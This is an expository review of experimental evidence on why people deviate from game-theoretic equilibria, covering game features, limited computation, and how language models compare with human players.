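No experiment on this scale has yet used players from very different populations, but the gap between the Row players in Virginia and Beijing suggests that population could matter. A model that uses only the payoffs must make the same prediction for both groups, so it will be wrong by more than 20 percentage points for at least one of them. Practice may explain part of the gap, but such a model can't account for practice either.

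## Which features of a game predict the direction of the deviation?

The neural network trained on 2,416 games forecasts play almost as well as any forecaster could, but nobody can read a rule from its weights. An experimenter with a new game usually wants to know whether people will choose above or below the equilibrium, and why. Several features of a game predict the direction, but payoff errors and level-k thinking often imply the same one, so a correct prediction may not favour either explanation.

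### The cost of aiming too high or too low

In 1994 the economist Kaushik Basu described two travellers whose airline has lost identical antiques. The manager asks each to claim a value without consulting the other, and pays both the lower claim. The traveller who claimed less also receives a bonus of T cents, and the one who claimed more pays a penalty of T cents. Suppose claims can run from 180 to 300 cents. If both claim 300, either gains by claiming 299 instead and collecting the bonus. The other then does better by claiming 298. This undercutting continues down to 180, which is the only equilibrium whenever T is above 1.

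The size of T affects the cost of mistakes but not the equilibrium. Against a claim of 250, the best reply is 249, and any claim above 250 earns 2T − 1 cents less. When T is 5, claiming too much costs at most 9 cents, while claiming 180 against someone who claims 300 costs 119. When T is 180, claiming too much can cost 359 cents, while claiming too little still costs at most 119. Payoff-sensitive errors should therefore raise claims when T is small and have little effect when T is large.

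When Goeree and Holt ran both versions in Virginia, claims averaged about 280 when T was 5 and about 201 when it was 180. Choice errors can't explain the average of 280, because random claims average only 240. Level-k thinking can explain it, because a level-1 player, who expects a random claim, does best by claiming 300 − 2T, or the minimum of 180 if that is higher. The best claim is therefore 290 when T is 5 and 180 when T is 180.

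Practice doesn't remove the pattern. Capra and others had already run ten-round versions, published in 1999, with claims between 80 and 200 cents. In the last rounds, claims averaged about 195 with a penalty of 5 cents and about 81 with a penalty of 80. Goeree and colleagues note that the precision fitted to these claims later predicted prices in Capra's pricing game. In the more competitive version of that game, level-1 sellers should charge 90, and the first-round average was 88, but prices then fell towards 80. Level-k thinking described the first round well, but a model combining payoff errors with correct beliefs did better once sellers had seen what others charged.

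The two explanations predict different responses to the other player's penalty. A traveller with payoff errors and correct beliefs claims less when that penalty is large, because they expect the other player to claim less. A level-1 traveller ignores it. In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca changed the two penalties separately and found that the player's own penalty accounted for the whole effect of changing both. That favours level 1, but a higher penalty for the other player did lower claims when the player's own penalty was small, which level 1 does not predict.

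Other accounts also get the direction right. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) assumes that players concentrate on actions they could not regret too badly. That leaves claims from 240 to 300 when T is 5, but only 180 and 181 when T is 180. *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?* (2024) describes Roberts's proposal that people are unsure whether they prefer 99 to 100 when the maximum claim is 100. If so, the chain of undercutting never properly starts, and a larger penalty makes the preference clearer.

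First-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the amount bid, are a harder test. Suppose two bidders each privately value the object at some amount between 0 and 100, all equally likely. In equilibrium both bid half their value, but people in laboratories usually bid more. Against an equilibrium bidder, someone who values the object at 80 expects to earn 32 by bidding 40 and 30 by bidding either 30 or 50, so small errors cost the same in both directions. A level-1 bidder who expects a random bid between 0 and 100 also bids 40. Neither theory offers an obvious explanation for overbidding here, but risk aversion does. If each bidder's utility were the square root of the money earned, both would bid two thirds of their value in equilibrium.

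In 2002 Goeree, Holt and Palfrey published an auction experiment in which bidding too much and bidding too little had unequal costs. The possible values were 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11 dollars in a low-value auction and 0, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 12 in a high-value one. Bids had to be whole dollars, and the equilibrium bids were 0 to 5 in both auctions. For bidders who should bid 3 in the low-value auction, bidding a dollar too much costs 25 cents on average and bidding a dollar too little costs 8. In the high-value auction these costs are reversed. People overbid in both auctions, and overbid more in the high-value one. A model with payoff errors predicted the difference between the auctions, but it also needed risk aversion to explain the overbidding in the low-value auction.

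### Whether others' high choices push a player up or down

Actions are strategic complements if a player wants to choose higher when others do, and strategic substitutes if the player wants to choose lower. For example, prices are complements for companies that follow each other's prices. In a theory John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman published in 1985, some players are naive and sophisticated players take this into account. Under complements, the sophisticated players imitate the naive ones and enlarge the deviation from equilibrium. Under substitutes, they move in the opposite direction and shrink it.

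Two variants of the guessing game show the size of the effect. In the complements game the target is 20 plus two thirds of the others' average, and in the substitutes game it is 100 minus two thirds of that average. In both games, the equilibrium is for everyone to pick 60. Suppose half of a large group always picks 50, and the other half knows this and picks the best reply.

- If the sophisticated half ignored the others and picked 60, the average would be 55.
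- In the complements game they pick 55, which lowers the average to 52.5.
- In the substitutes game they pick 62.5, which raises the average to 56.25.

The same naive players produce a deviation of 7.5 points in one game and 3.75 in the other. The average is below 60 in both games because the naive players start below 60. Whether actions are complements or substitutes mainly determines the size of the deviation, and the starting point determines its direction.

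In 2009, Angela Sutan and Marc Willinger found the difference in groups of eight. *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games* (Hanaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test with 1,432 students in groups of different sizes. The table gives the average distance of a student's first choice from 60. Random picks between 0 and 100 would be 26 away on average.

| Group size | Complements | Substitutes |
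|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 | 21.9 |
| 3 | 24.5 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 25.6 | 24.7 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 18.4 |
| 8 | 23.4 | 9.2 |
| Not known to the students | 21.0 | 15.5 |

The gap is statistically significant in groups of five or more. With two players the games are the same, because whoever is closer to 60 wins in both. Choosing 60 is then never worse than choosing another number, whatever the opponent does. The students still missed it by more than 21 points on average, which a wrong belief about the opponent can't explain.

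Simple level-k thinking doesn't predict the gap between complements and substitutes, because at each level choices are equally far from the equilibrium of 60 in both games. Starting from an average of 50, levels 1, 2 and 3 choose 53.3, 55.6 and 57.0 under complements and 66.7, 55.6 and 63.0 under substitutes. A gap appears if players respond to a mixture of all lower levels, because under substitutes naive players are below 60 and level-1 players above it, so their deviations partly cancel out. If players in a large group take two steps of reasoning on average, a level-2 player is 5.2 points from equilibrium under complements and 0.7 under substitutes. When Hanaki and colleagues added payoff errors, the model predicted a gap for groups of three or more, but the data showed one only for groups of five or more.

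The effect can last when people play repeatedly. Fehr and Tyran (2007), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, had people set prices for many periods, then announced a change in the money supply that lowered the equilibrium price. The complements and substitutes versions had the same equilibrium, and the same error reduced earnings by the same amount in each. Under substitutes, prices did not differ significantly from equilibrium even immediately after the change. Under complements, they differed significantly for eight periods, because many people expected others to stay near the old price.

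People also seemed to reason less well under complements. After the announcement, 49 percent of participants held rational expectations about others' prices under substitutes, against 26 percent under complements. Fehr and Tyran argue that a person who expects others not to adjust makes a larger, more visible and more costly forecasting error under substitutes. Under complements, everyone follows the others, so each person's error is harder to notice.

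Some of the difference may come from how experimenters lay out the payoffs. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) reports that changing which numbers stood out in the payoff tables reduced the gap in initial price adjustment by 59 percent, and attributes the rest to people seeing fewer prices worth considering under substitutes. This objection doesn't apply to the guessing games, which have no payoff tables, although the numbers 20 and 100 stand out in their rules.

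### How much room the market has

Entry games have substitutes and only two actions. Suppose 20 people each decide whether to enter a market with a fixed capacity. Staying out pays a set amount. Entering pays that amount plus 10 cents for every unfilled place, or minus 10 cents for every entrant beyond capacity. In the equilibrium where everyone enters with the same probability, each player must expect the other 19 to leave one place on average, so the probability is (capacity − 1)/19.

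| Capacity | Equilibrium entrants | Logit QRE (λ = 0.02) | Mixture of levels (average of 1.5 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| 16 | 15.8 | 12.8 | 12.7 |

Both theories predict more entrants than in equilibrium when the market is small and fewer when it is large. In the QRE, errors push the entry rate towards one half. Some people stay out because they expect crowding, but too few to cancel the errors. In the mixture, level-0 players enter half the time, and higher-level players only partly correct for them. Because both theories predict this pattern, observing it gives little evidence about its cause.

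Entry experiments have generally found that people enter too often when capacity is low and too rarely when it is high, but the deviations are modest. Daniel Kahneman, who ran an early version, wrote in 1988 that to a psychologist the close match between entry and capacity "looks like magic". Camerer, Ho and Chong reported the same pattern of deviations in 2004 and reproduced it with a model in which players differ in how many steps of reasoning they do.

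The volunteer's dilemma has the same structure. If at least one member of a group volunteers, everyone receives 80 cents, but each volunteer pays 20, so each person would rather someone else did it. In equilibrium people volunteer 75 percent of the time in pairs and only 12 percent in groups of twelve. Goeree and colleagues report an experiment by Goeree, Holt and Angela Smith with groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12. The equilibrium rate in a group of three is one half, and in the four other sizes the observed rate lay between the equilibrium and one half. In equilibrium the chance that nobody volunteers rises from 12.5 percent in groups of three to 22 percent in groups of twelve. In the experiment it fell steadily as groups grew, because in a group of twelve somebody usually volunteers by mistake.

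In two-action games with complements, payoff errors instead push play away from the middle, and the size of the group can reverse the direction. In a game described by Goeree and colleagues, extra effort costs a player 0.4 and brings back 1 if everyone else in the group also makes it. In a pair, extra effort is worthwhile when the partner makes it more than 40 percent of the time. If half the players start with high effort, high effort is worthwhile, and play moves towards everyone choosing it. In a group of three, both of the others must choose high effort, so each must do so more than 63 percent of the time. The same starting point then leads to low effort.

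### Contests

In a contest, players spend money to win a prize, and everyone loses what they spent. In the standard version, each player's chance of winning is their share of the total spending. With two players and a prize of 100, each spends 25 in equilibrium.

People in contest experiments nearly always spend more than the equilibrium amount. Roman Sheremeta surveyed 30 of these experiments in 2013 and found significant overspending in 28, with a median of 72 percent above equilibrium. In the two-player contest, that would mean spending 43 instead of 25.

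Level-k thinking cannot produce this, and neither can any other theory in which a player who cares only about expected money responds optimally to beliefs. Suppose a player spends x and the opponent spends y. One more unit of spending raises the player's expected winnings by

100y / (x + y)²,

which is never more than 100/(4x), whatever y is. If x is above 25, the extra unit therefore always returns less than it costs. A player who is unsure about y averages over amounts that are all below the cost, so uncertainty changes nothing. A level-1 player who expects a random amount between 0 and 100 would spend only 19.

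Payoff-sensitive errors predict overspending, because against an opponent who spends 25, spending 10 too much costs 1.7 and spending 10 too little costs 2.5. But choices would have to be very noisy to produce an excess of 72 percent. People may also enjoy winning. In an experiment Sheremeta published in 2010, more than 40 percent of participants spent money to win a prize worth nothing. Some of this could be error, since errors can only go above the equilibrium of zero when the prize is worthless, but the right answer is easiest to see in that contest.

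### Labels and wording

Labels can also predict which action people will choose, though they don't appear in the payoffs as the earlier features do. In a hide-and-seek game that Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller designed, one player hides a prize in one of four boxes marked A, B, A, A, and the other opens one box. In equilibrium, both players choose each box a quarter of the time.

Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri analysed the data from this and similar games in 2007. The third box, the middle A, was chosen by 37 percent of hiders and 46 percent of seekers. Hiders should have avoided a box that seekers opened so often. Because they didn't, seekers won about 28 percent of the time instead of 25.

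Payoff errors that are i.i.d. predict no deviation here, because the payoffs treat the boxes identically and the only possible outcome is an even split. Label effects are therefore more direct evidence against this kind of noise than any effect of prizes, such as the own-payoff effect in matching pennies, which payoff errors also produce.

Crawford and Iriberri explain the result with level-k thinking. Their level-0 player is drawn to the boxes that stand out, the only B and the two at the ends. A level-1 hider avoids those and hides in the middle A. A level-2 seeker expects that and looks there. The explanation depends on deciding in advance which boxes stand out, and when Hargreaves Heap and colleagues tested a label-based assumption about level-0 players, it did not carry over between games. An experimenter can expect labels to cause a deviation in a game with symmetrical payoffs, but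 needs evidence about how people see those particular labels to predict its direction.

The form in which people give their answers can also matter. In a centipede game, two players take turns either ending the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot or passing. In the version that McKelvey and Palfrey tested in 1992, the first player could take 40 cents and leave 10, and each pass doubled both amounts and swapped who would get the larger one. In equilibrium the first player takes immediately. Only 7 percent did, and the rate of taking rose to 75 percent by the fourth and last move.

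Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, had people play six such games in three formats:

- Players decided move by move.
- Players committed in advance to one of the plans that lead to different outcomes.
- Players committed in advance to a plan covering every move, including moves that their own earlier choices would prevent.

A player who moves twice has three plans in the second format: take at the first chance, take at the second, or never take. A level-0 player choosing among them at random takes immediately a third of the time, compared with half the time when choosing move by move. The third format has four plans, two of which begin with taking, so the rate is again one half. Opponents who expect more passing should wait longer, so games should end later only in the second format.

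They did end later in all six games, although standard theory treats the formats as equivalent. The other two formats differed significantly in only one game. Level-k thinking of this kind predicted the direction of the differences, but it fitted their relative sizes only after Hu and colleagues added payoff errors.

These results are a problem for Teo's fourth signature, stability under rewording, which requires the residual to have a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 0.2 across wordings. A residual can fail this test because people respond to wording in a regular way. Hu and colleagues' residual changed with the format, but predictably. In Fehr and Tyran's *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, people adjusted their prices much more slowly when the same payoffs were stated in nominal rather than inflation-adjusted terms.

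A residual made up of choice errors would also pass the test, even though it has no structure. In small samples, nearly every residual fails. Suppose 60 percent of people choose an action that the equilibrium predicts 50 percent will choose, a residual of 10 points. With 25 people per wording, chance alone gives a coefficient of variation of about 1, and getting it down to 0.2 would take about 600 people per wording.

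Teo's first signature treats dependence on framing as a sign of structure, so the two signatures conflict unless we can distinguish a paraphrase from a frame. Fehr and Tyran's two versions were equivalent descriptions but still produced different behaviour. A better test would be to follow Hu and colleagues and predict which wordings will move the residual, and in which direction, before checking the results.

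### A known opponent or a crowd

Teo also predicts larger residuals when people face a specific individual, such as a named partner in a bargaining game, than when they see only an aggregate, such as an anonymous crowd in a guessing game. The gap should be at least d = 0.5, where d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. This prediction covers only the size of the deviation, not whether it is up or down.

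The paper does not test the prediction, which Teo describes as restating a known regularity, that people care more about others whom they can identify. Teo calls the existing comparisons "too thin and too heterogeneous to constitute a real test". In the proposed experiment, the same people would play at least three games. Teo asks for enough participants to detect a gap of 0.25 in one place and 0.5 in another. Comparing two separate groups would take about 250 people in each for the smaller gap and about 64 for the larger.

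Simpler experiments suggest that a gap of 0.5 is optimistic. Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy reported in 2008 that people who learned their partner's family name gave away more in a dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. The name made no significant difference in an ultimatum game, in which the other person can reject the offer. This weakens Teo's prediction, which concerns strategic games. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis of the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to help a particular person more than a statistical one, found an average correlation of 0.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.1, although helping a victim is different from playing a game.

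Comparing different games can't settle the question, because facing one opponent usually also creates different incentives from facing a crowd. In Hanaki and colleagues' guessing games, students facing one opponent were about as far from equilibrium as those in groups of eight when choices were strategic complements, and more than twice as far when they were strategic substitutes. All the opponents were anonymous, so identifiability can't explain that difference. Teo suggests using contests, because an experimenter can either name the rival or show only a group total that includes the rival, without changing the payoffs.

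The opponent's identity can also matter because it affects how players expect the opponent to reason. Teo cites Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), who found that people choose lower numbers in a guessing game, closer to the equilibrium, against language models than against humans. A test of identifiability would therefore need to hold constant players' beliefs about the opponent's skill.

The table shows what each feature predicts and whether the two main theories predicted it. "Payoff errors" here means i.i.d. errors with correct beliefs.

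| Feature | Predicted direction | Main result | Payoff errors | Level-k thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty in the traveler's dilemma | Claims far above equilibrium | Average of 280 with a low penalty and 201 with a high one; equilibrium 180 | Yes | Yes |
| Cheap overbidding in auctions | Higher bids | More overbidding where it was cheaper | Yes, but overbidding elsewhere needs risk aversion | No |
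| Complements instead of substitutes | Larger deviation, on the side where naive players start | 23.4 against 9.2 points from equilibrium in groups of eight | Yes, in combination with levels | Only if players expect a mixture of levels |
| Market capacity | Too many entrants when low, too few when high | Found in entry games; similar pull in the volunteer's dilemma | Yes | Yes, with a mixture of levels |
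| Contest for a prize | Spending above equilibrium | Median excess of 72 percent | Yes, though the size needs much noise | No |
| Labels that stand out | Depends on how people see the labels | Middle A chosen by 37 percent of hiders and 46 percent of seekers; equilibrium 25 percent | No | Only with a suitable starting guess |
| Choosing from a shortened list of plans | Centipede games end later | Later in all six games | Not the main prediction tested | Yes |
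| Identifiable opponent | Larger deviation, no direction given | No test in Teo's paper; mixed evidence elsewhere | No | No |

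## Is limited computation the cause?

Features of a game can help predict which way people will deviate from equilibrium without explaining why. Limited computation is one proposed cause. To test it, researchers can make a game harder, or have people play with less time, memory or skill, while keeping the payoffs the same. If limited computation is the cause, deviations should grow in the direction the theory predicts, and shrink when the game gets easier.

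Even if deviations from equilibrium grow as expected, the mechanism remains uncertain. Suppose everyone in a guessing game with a target of two thirds of the average is at level 2 and picks 22. If a distraction makes a fifth of them pick at random, the average rises to 28. If it instead makes half of them reason one step less and pick 33, the average also rises to 28. An experimenter has to look at individual choices to tell noisier play from shallower reasoning.

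### An index of difficulty

The models that best predicted play in 2,416 games let the amount of noise vary from game to game. Zhu and colleagues attributed this variation to difficulty and built an index to test the idea. They used a form of regression that drops weak predictors to find which of 18 features of the payoff table predicted the noise their model had estimated for each game. The regression kept seven features. They are on a common scale, so their weights are comparable, and a positive weight means noisier choices.

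| Feature of the game | Weight |
|---|---|
| Player's highest possible payoff minus the opponent's | +0.85 |
| An equilibrium gives both players their highest payoff | −0.80 |
| Spread of the player's own payoffs | +0.40 |
| Steps of best response needed to reach a settled choice | +0.38 |
| Player's highest possible payoff | +0.30 |
| Size of the trade-off between the player's actions | +0.28 |
| Distance from a symmetric game | −0.09 |

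The trade-off feature is the average size of the payoff gap between Row's two actions, minus the gap between their average payoffs. In the example game from the experiment, Row gets 17 cents from A and 34 from B if Column plays C, and 30 from A and 15 from B if Column plays D. The gaps of 17 and 15 cents average 16 cents, but B is better against C and A is better against D, so their average payoffs differ by only 1 cent. The trade-off is 16 − 1 = 15 cents. It would be zero if one action were better in both columns.

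This feature and the number of steps plausibly measure mental work, and an equilibrium that is best for everyone is easy to spot. The other features are less clearly measures of difficulty. Doubling every payoff would raise the player's highest payoff and the spread without making the problem harder, so the weights on those two features may only mean that errors grow with the stakes. Zhu and colleagues had expected a higher top payoff to make a game simpler, and found the opposite. The feature with the largest weight is how much more the player can win than the opponent. A larger gap takes no extra arithmetic, but it would matter to someone who dislikes taking the larger share.

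Together the seven features explain a third of the variation in estimated noise. The same method explains only 2 percent of the variation in how much noise players seem to expect from their opponents.

Zhu and colleagues then compared the index with two measures they had not used to build it. Its correlation with response time was 0.21 in the main experiment and 0.23 in a follow-up with new games and new people. In the follow-up, they also asked people after each choice how certain they were that it was their best one. The index's correlation with their uncertainty was 0.24.

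A correlation of 0.21 means that the index accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in response time between games. If two games are picked at random, people will spend longer on the one with the higher index about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if index and time were unrelated. The link is real, because with more than 2,400 games chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above 0.04. The true correlation is probably higher than 0.21, because each game's time is the median of only about 39 people and is therefore noisy.

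But with correlations this small, slow and doubtful choices could have many other causes. A player who wants to earn more but doesn't want to leave the other player with little would also hesitate, and the index is high in games where that conflict is likely. The follow-up did confirm that choices respond less to payoffs in games with a high index. In experiments on individual economic decisions, Xavier Gabaix and Thomas Graeber likewise found that people make larger errors on harder problems and respond less to the numbers in them.

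### Hard moves in chess

Chess comes closer to holding incentives fixed, since a winning move has the same payoff whether or not it is hard to find. In *Complexity and Choice*, Salant and Spenkuch (2022) analysed hundreds of millions of moves by experienced players. Their model builds on Simon's idea that people look for an option that is good enough. In one simple version, the player judges moves one at a time, with larger errors for complex moves, and plays the first that seems to clear a threshold.

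Suppose a good move lies one unit above the threshold. The player accepts it 84 percent of the time if the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and 69 percent if the standard deviation is 2. The player accepts a bad move one unit below the threshold 16 and 31 percent of the time, respectively. If complexity makes the errors larger, players should therefore choose good moves less often and bad moves more often, and Salant and Spenkuch found both patterns.

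Errors in judging payoffs need not by themselves produce the first pattern. A player who compares all the moves and picks the one that seems best may choose a good move more often when it is complex, because a large error in its favour can lift it above many rivals. Suppose one move is worth a unit more than each of 20 others, and every error has a standard deviation of 1. The player finds the best move about 22 percent of the time. If the standard deviation for that move alone rises to 3, the player finds it 39 percent of the time. In *Complexity and Satisficing*, the later version of the study, Salant and Spenkuch therefore reject models in which players maximise. They also confirm by experiment that complexity leads people to misjudge an option's value.

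Skill and extra time both weakened the effect of complexity, as we would expect if limited computation were the cause. The positions were not randomly assigned, so complex moves may differ from simple ones in other ways. Still, chess players care little about their opponents' welfare during a game, and a winning move wins against any reply, so neither kindness nor beliefs about the opponent can easily account for the results.

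### Less time and less memory

Experimenters can also restrict players' computation directly by limiting their time. In *Complexity, attention, and choice in games under time constraints*, Spiliopoulos, Ortmann and Zhang predict that players in 29 payoff-table games should look up fewer payoffs as the limit tightens, turn to rules that take less processing, and change their choices systematically. Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter's 2006 experiment on the guessing game fits the general idea, since groups with more time moved toward equilibrium faster and earned more.

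In the 11–20 game, time pressure had the opposite effect. The original version gives no bonus for a tie, and its equilibrium is a mix of the numbers from 15 to 20, with 15 and 16 each chosen a quarter of the time. Players with plenty of time mostly choose 17, 18 or 19. Florian Lindner and Sutter reported in 2013 that rushed players came closer to the equilibrium mix, perhaps by coincidence. If rushed players chose more randomly, they would pick low numbers more often, which could bring the group closer to equilibrium without anyone reasoning further. The size of the residual is therefore a poor measure of computation in games where random play is fairly close to equilibrium.

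Making people remember something also uses up mental resources. Allred, Duffy and Smith (2014), in *Cognitive load and strategic sophistication*, gave people either a difficult or an easy number to memorise, had them play a game once, and then asked for the number. They repeated this with ten payoff-table games, a version of the 11–20 game and a guessing game. The relationship between memory load and depth of reasoning changed direction across their measures.

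An earlier draft, also called *Cognitive Load and Strategic Sophistication*, attributes this to two opposing effects. Memorizing the harder number makes it more difficult to work out a best response, but also changes how players rate themselves against others. Players who feel handicapped may expect their opponents to reason further than they do, and so choose a lower number in the guessing game. The net effect depends on the game. Because a memory task can change players' beliefs without changing payoffs, it does not isolate the effect of limited computation.

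### Abler players

If limited computation causes the deviations, people who reason well should deviate less. Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, gave 780 students a 60-question test of reasoning with patterns and split each session into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half. Students then played a guessing game ten times in fixed groups of three. In each round, the player whose guess was closest to 70 percent of the group's average guess won $6. Everyone knew which half each member of their group came from.

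In the last two rounds, all three players chose the equilibrium number, 0, in 29 percent of cases in high-scoring groups, 15 percent in mixed groups and 13 percent in low-scoring groups. Higher ability more than doubled the rate, but even after eight rounds of practice, at least one player in the high-scoring groups still chose another number about seven times in ten.

Students' responses to their partners are more informative. High scorers reasoned further when their partners were also high scorers, while low scorers did not adjust. Alaoui and Penta's model, in which people stop reasoning when another step takes too much effort, predicts this difference if low scorers were already reasoning as far as they could. Gill and Prowse estimate that low scorers in mixed groups earned $7.75 less than they would have at the most profitable level of reasoning, and that high scorers in high-scoring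 groups fell short by $4.59. Students earned $20 on average, excluding the show-up fee.

Researchers cannot assign ability at random, so other traits may explain part of the gap. Gill and Prowse measured the personality of 270 of the students. Those who were more agreeable and emotionally stable also chose numbers closer to equilibrium, although the effect of ability was about 75 percent larger.

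Gill and Rosokha found a similar result for reasoning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but a different one for behaviour. Among the students they could classify as level 1 or level 2, those with a test score one standard deviation higher were about 9 percentage points more likely to be level 2. Experience had a larger effect, as students were 22 points more likely to be level 2 in the 25th match than in the first. Students with higher scores did not gain more from experience than others.

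How deeper reasoning changed play depended on the payoff from mutual cooperation. When that payoff was low, 84 percent of level-2 students planned to defect in every round of the first match, compared with 27 percent of level-1 students. When it was high, no level-2 student chose a plan that began with defection. Ability did not predict how much people cooperated overall. Defection and cooperation can both be equilibria in this game because each match could always continue for another round, so neither is a clear deviation.

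Eugenio Proto and colleagues had earlier found that people with higher cognitive ability cooperate more in such games because they make fewer mistakes in carrying out their strategies. Gill and Rosokha's experiment ruled out those mistakes by having a computer carry out the strategies. Limits on attention can therefore show up as random slips as well as shallow reasoning. The link with ability is not universal, since scores on Georganas and colleagues' quizzes mostly did not predict players' levels of reasoning.

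### Offers that need no calculation

Calculation has little to do with rejections in the ultimatum game. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of fairness, published in 1999, explains a rejection by subtracting something from the responder's payoff for being behind:

own payoff − α × (other's payoff − own payoff).

Accepting $2 out of $10 is worth 2 − 6α to the responder, and rejecting is worth zero because both players then get nothing, so the responder rejects if α is above one third. A responder who is indifferent between accepting and rejecting $3, the 30 percent mark that Teo gives, has an α of 0.75.

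Where the offer comes from also matters. Sally Blount found in 1995 that the smallest share of $10 people would accept fell from about $3 to little more than $1 when a random device chose the split instead of a person with a stake in the result. The sum is the same in both cases, but responders have no one to resent when the device chooses.

Time also affects these decisions, but an effect of time pressure in an experiment is not always a sign of limited computation. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel reported in 2011 that people accepted fewer than 20 percent of low offers when they answered at once, but 65 to 75 percent when they had to wait about ten minutes. The wait probably let their anger cool, since they had nothing more to work out.

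### Giving to computers

Public-goods games are harder to interpret, because kindness and misunderstanding both lead people to give. In 2002 Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban separated the two by having some people each play with three computers. They told these people that their partners were computers and fixed the computers' gifts in advance. A gift then cost the giver money and helped nobody else, so kindness could not explain it.

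People still gave about half as much to groups of computer players as others gave to groups of humans. Houser and Kurzban concluded that confusion accounts for about half of all giving, and that giving declined over the rounds entirely because people became less confused. Menietti and colleagues designed games with the equilibrium on either side of the middle of the range of possible contributions, and their results suggested that errors account for a somewhat larger share of giving.

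Many researchers divide people into conditional cooperators, who give more when others do, and free riders, who give nothing. In 2016, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West found the same types when people played with computers. People's behaviour with computers was correlated with their behaviour with humans, and those who misunderstood how to maximise their income gave more. Passing the usual control questions did not guarantee that a person understood the game.

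But people who give to computers may be misapplying a social habit from everyday life rather than miscalculating. In 2013 Ralph-Christopher Bayer, Elke Renner and Rupert Sausgruber had some players play without knowing the rules, so that they could learn only from their own earnings. This simple learning could not produce the pattern of giving seen in the standard game, and the researchers concluded that cooperation is not just a product of confusion. A 2019 working paper by Chenna Reddy Cotla and Ragan Petrie attributes contributions to a combination of social preferences and learning from payoffs.

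It is also unclear whether confusion should count as limited computation. Working out that a gift of one cent brings back half a cent takes a single division, but confused players seem not to realise that this is the calculation to make. Clearer payoff tables, like those Menietti and colleagues used, help them see this.

### Expecting less of others

A player who can solve a game may still ignore the solution because the opponent probably won't play it. Gill and Prowse describe a 2012 experiment by Marina Agranov and others in which undergraduates new to the guessing game reasoned further, on average, when their opponents were graduate students with some experience of it. The undergraduates' abilities had not changed, so some of them must ordinarily reason less far than they can.

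Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, find that people choose lower numbers against language models than against humans, mainly because more of them choose 0. The change came mostly from people who reasoned well. They could evidently find the equilibrium, but against humans they chose higher numbers, which is profitable when the others will not play 0.

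The evidence from chess players is less settled. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2009 that 69 percent of the chess players who moved first in a centipede game took the money at once, which is the equilibrium move, and that every grandmaster did. In a close replication in 2011, Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found that only 4 percent took it at once, and no grandmaster did. Grandmasters can reason backwards from the end of a short game, so if the replication is right, beliefs or preferences must explain why they passed.

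In a game with only one player, deviations from equilibrium can't come from kindness to an opponent or from guesses about what an opponent will choose. Ciril Bosch-Rosa and Thomas Meissner published an experiment with such a game in 2020. Each person picks two numbers and earns more the closer each number is to two thirds of the average of the two, so the best choice is 0 for both. A majority of participants failed to understand the structure of the game. This is among the best evidence that something like limited computation produces deviations.

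Bosch-Rosa and Meissner also found that people who understood the one-player game predicted other people's choices more accurately and responded better to their own predictions. A wrong belief about an opponent can therefore come from a poor understanding of the game, which makes it hard to tell how much of the residual is due to beliefs and how much to limited computation.

### Language models as a comparison

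Teo contrasts people with large language models, which are trained to predict text. On this account, a model's training text includes worked solutions to famous games, which the model retrieves without doing the calculation, so its residual in textbook games should be about zero. Teo's table of earlier studies includes a counterexample. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where equilibrium cooperation is zero, GPT-3.5, an early model, cooperated 65 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people. If the solution was in its training text, a large residual can arise without any shortage of computation.

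Other older models showed patterns from round to round. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, on a version of rock-paper-scissors. The next choice depended significantly on the last result in 63 of 126 model runs, compared with 36 of 90 people.

Wang and colleagues had newer models play against the same 15 computer programs that 411 people had faced. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, while the smaller GPT OSS 120B did not. The textbook strategy is to choose at random, which wins a third of the time. The stronger models did better than that by learning their opponents' patterns.

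High cooperation does not always count against Teo. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found that seven models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, cooperated in 89 to 95 percent of the rounds with usable answers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Because the models did not know when the game would end, cooperation could be an equilibrium.

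The idea that models retrieve solutions has better support. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that answered named textbook games perfectly. On unnamed zero-sum games with random payoffs, its best of four attempts came close to equilibrium in only 34 percent of games with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five.
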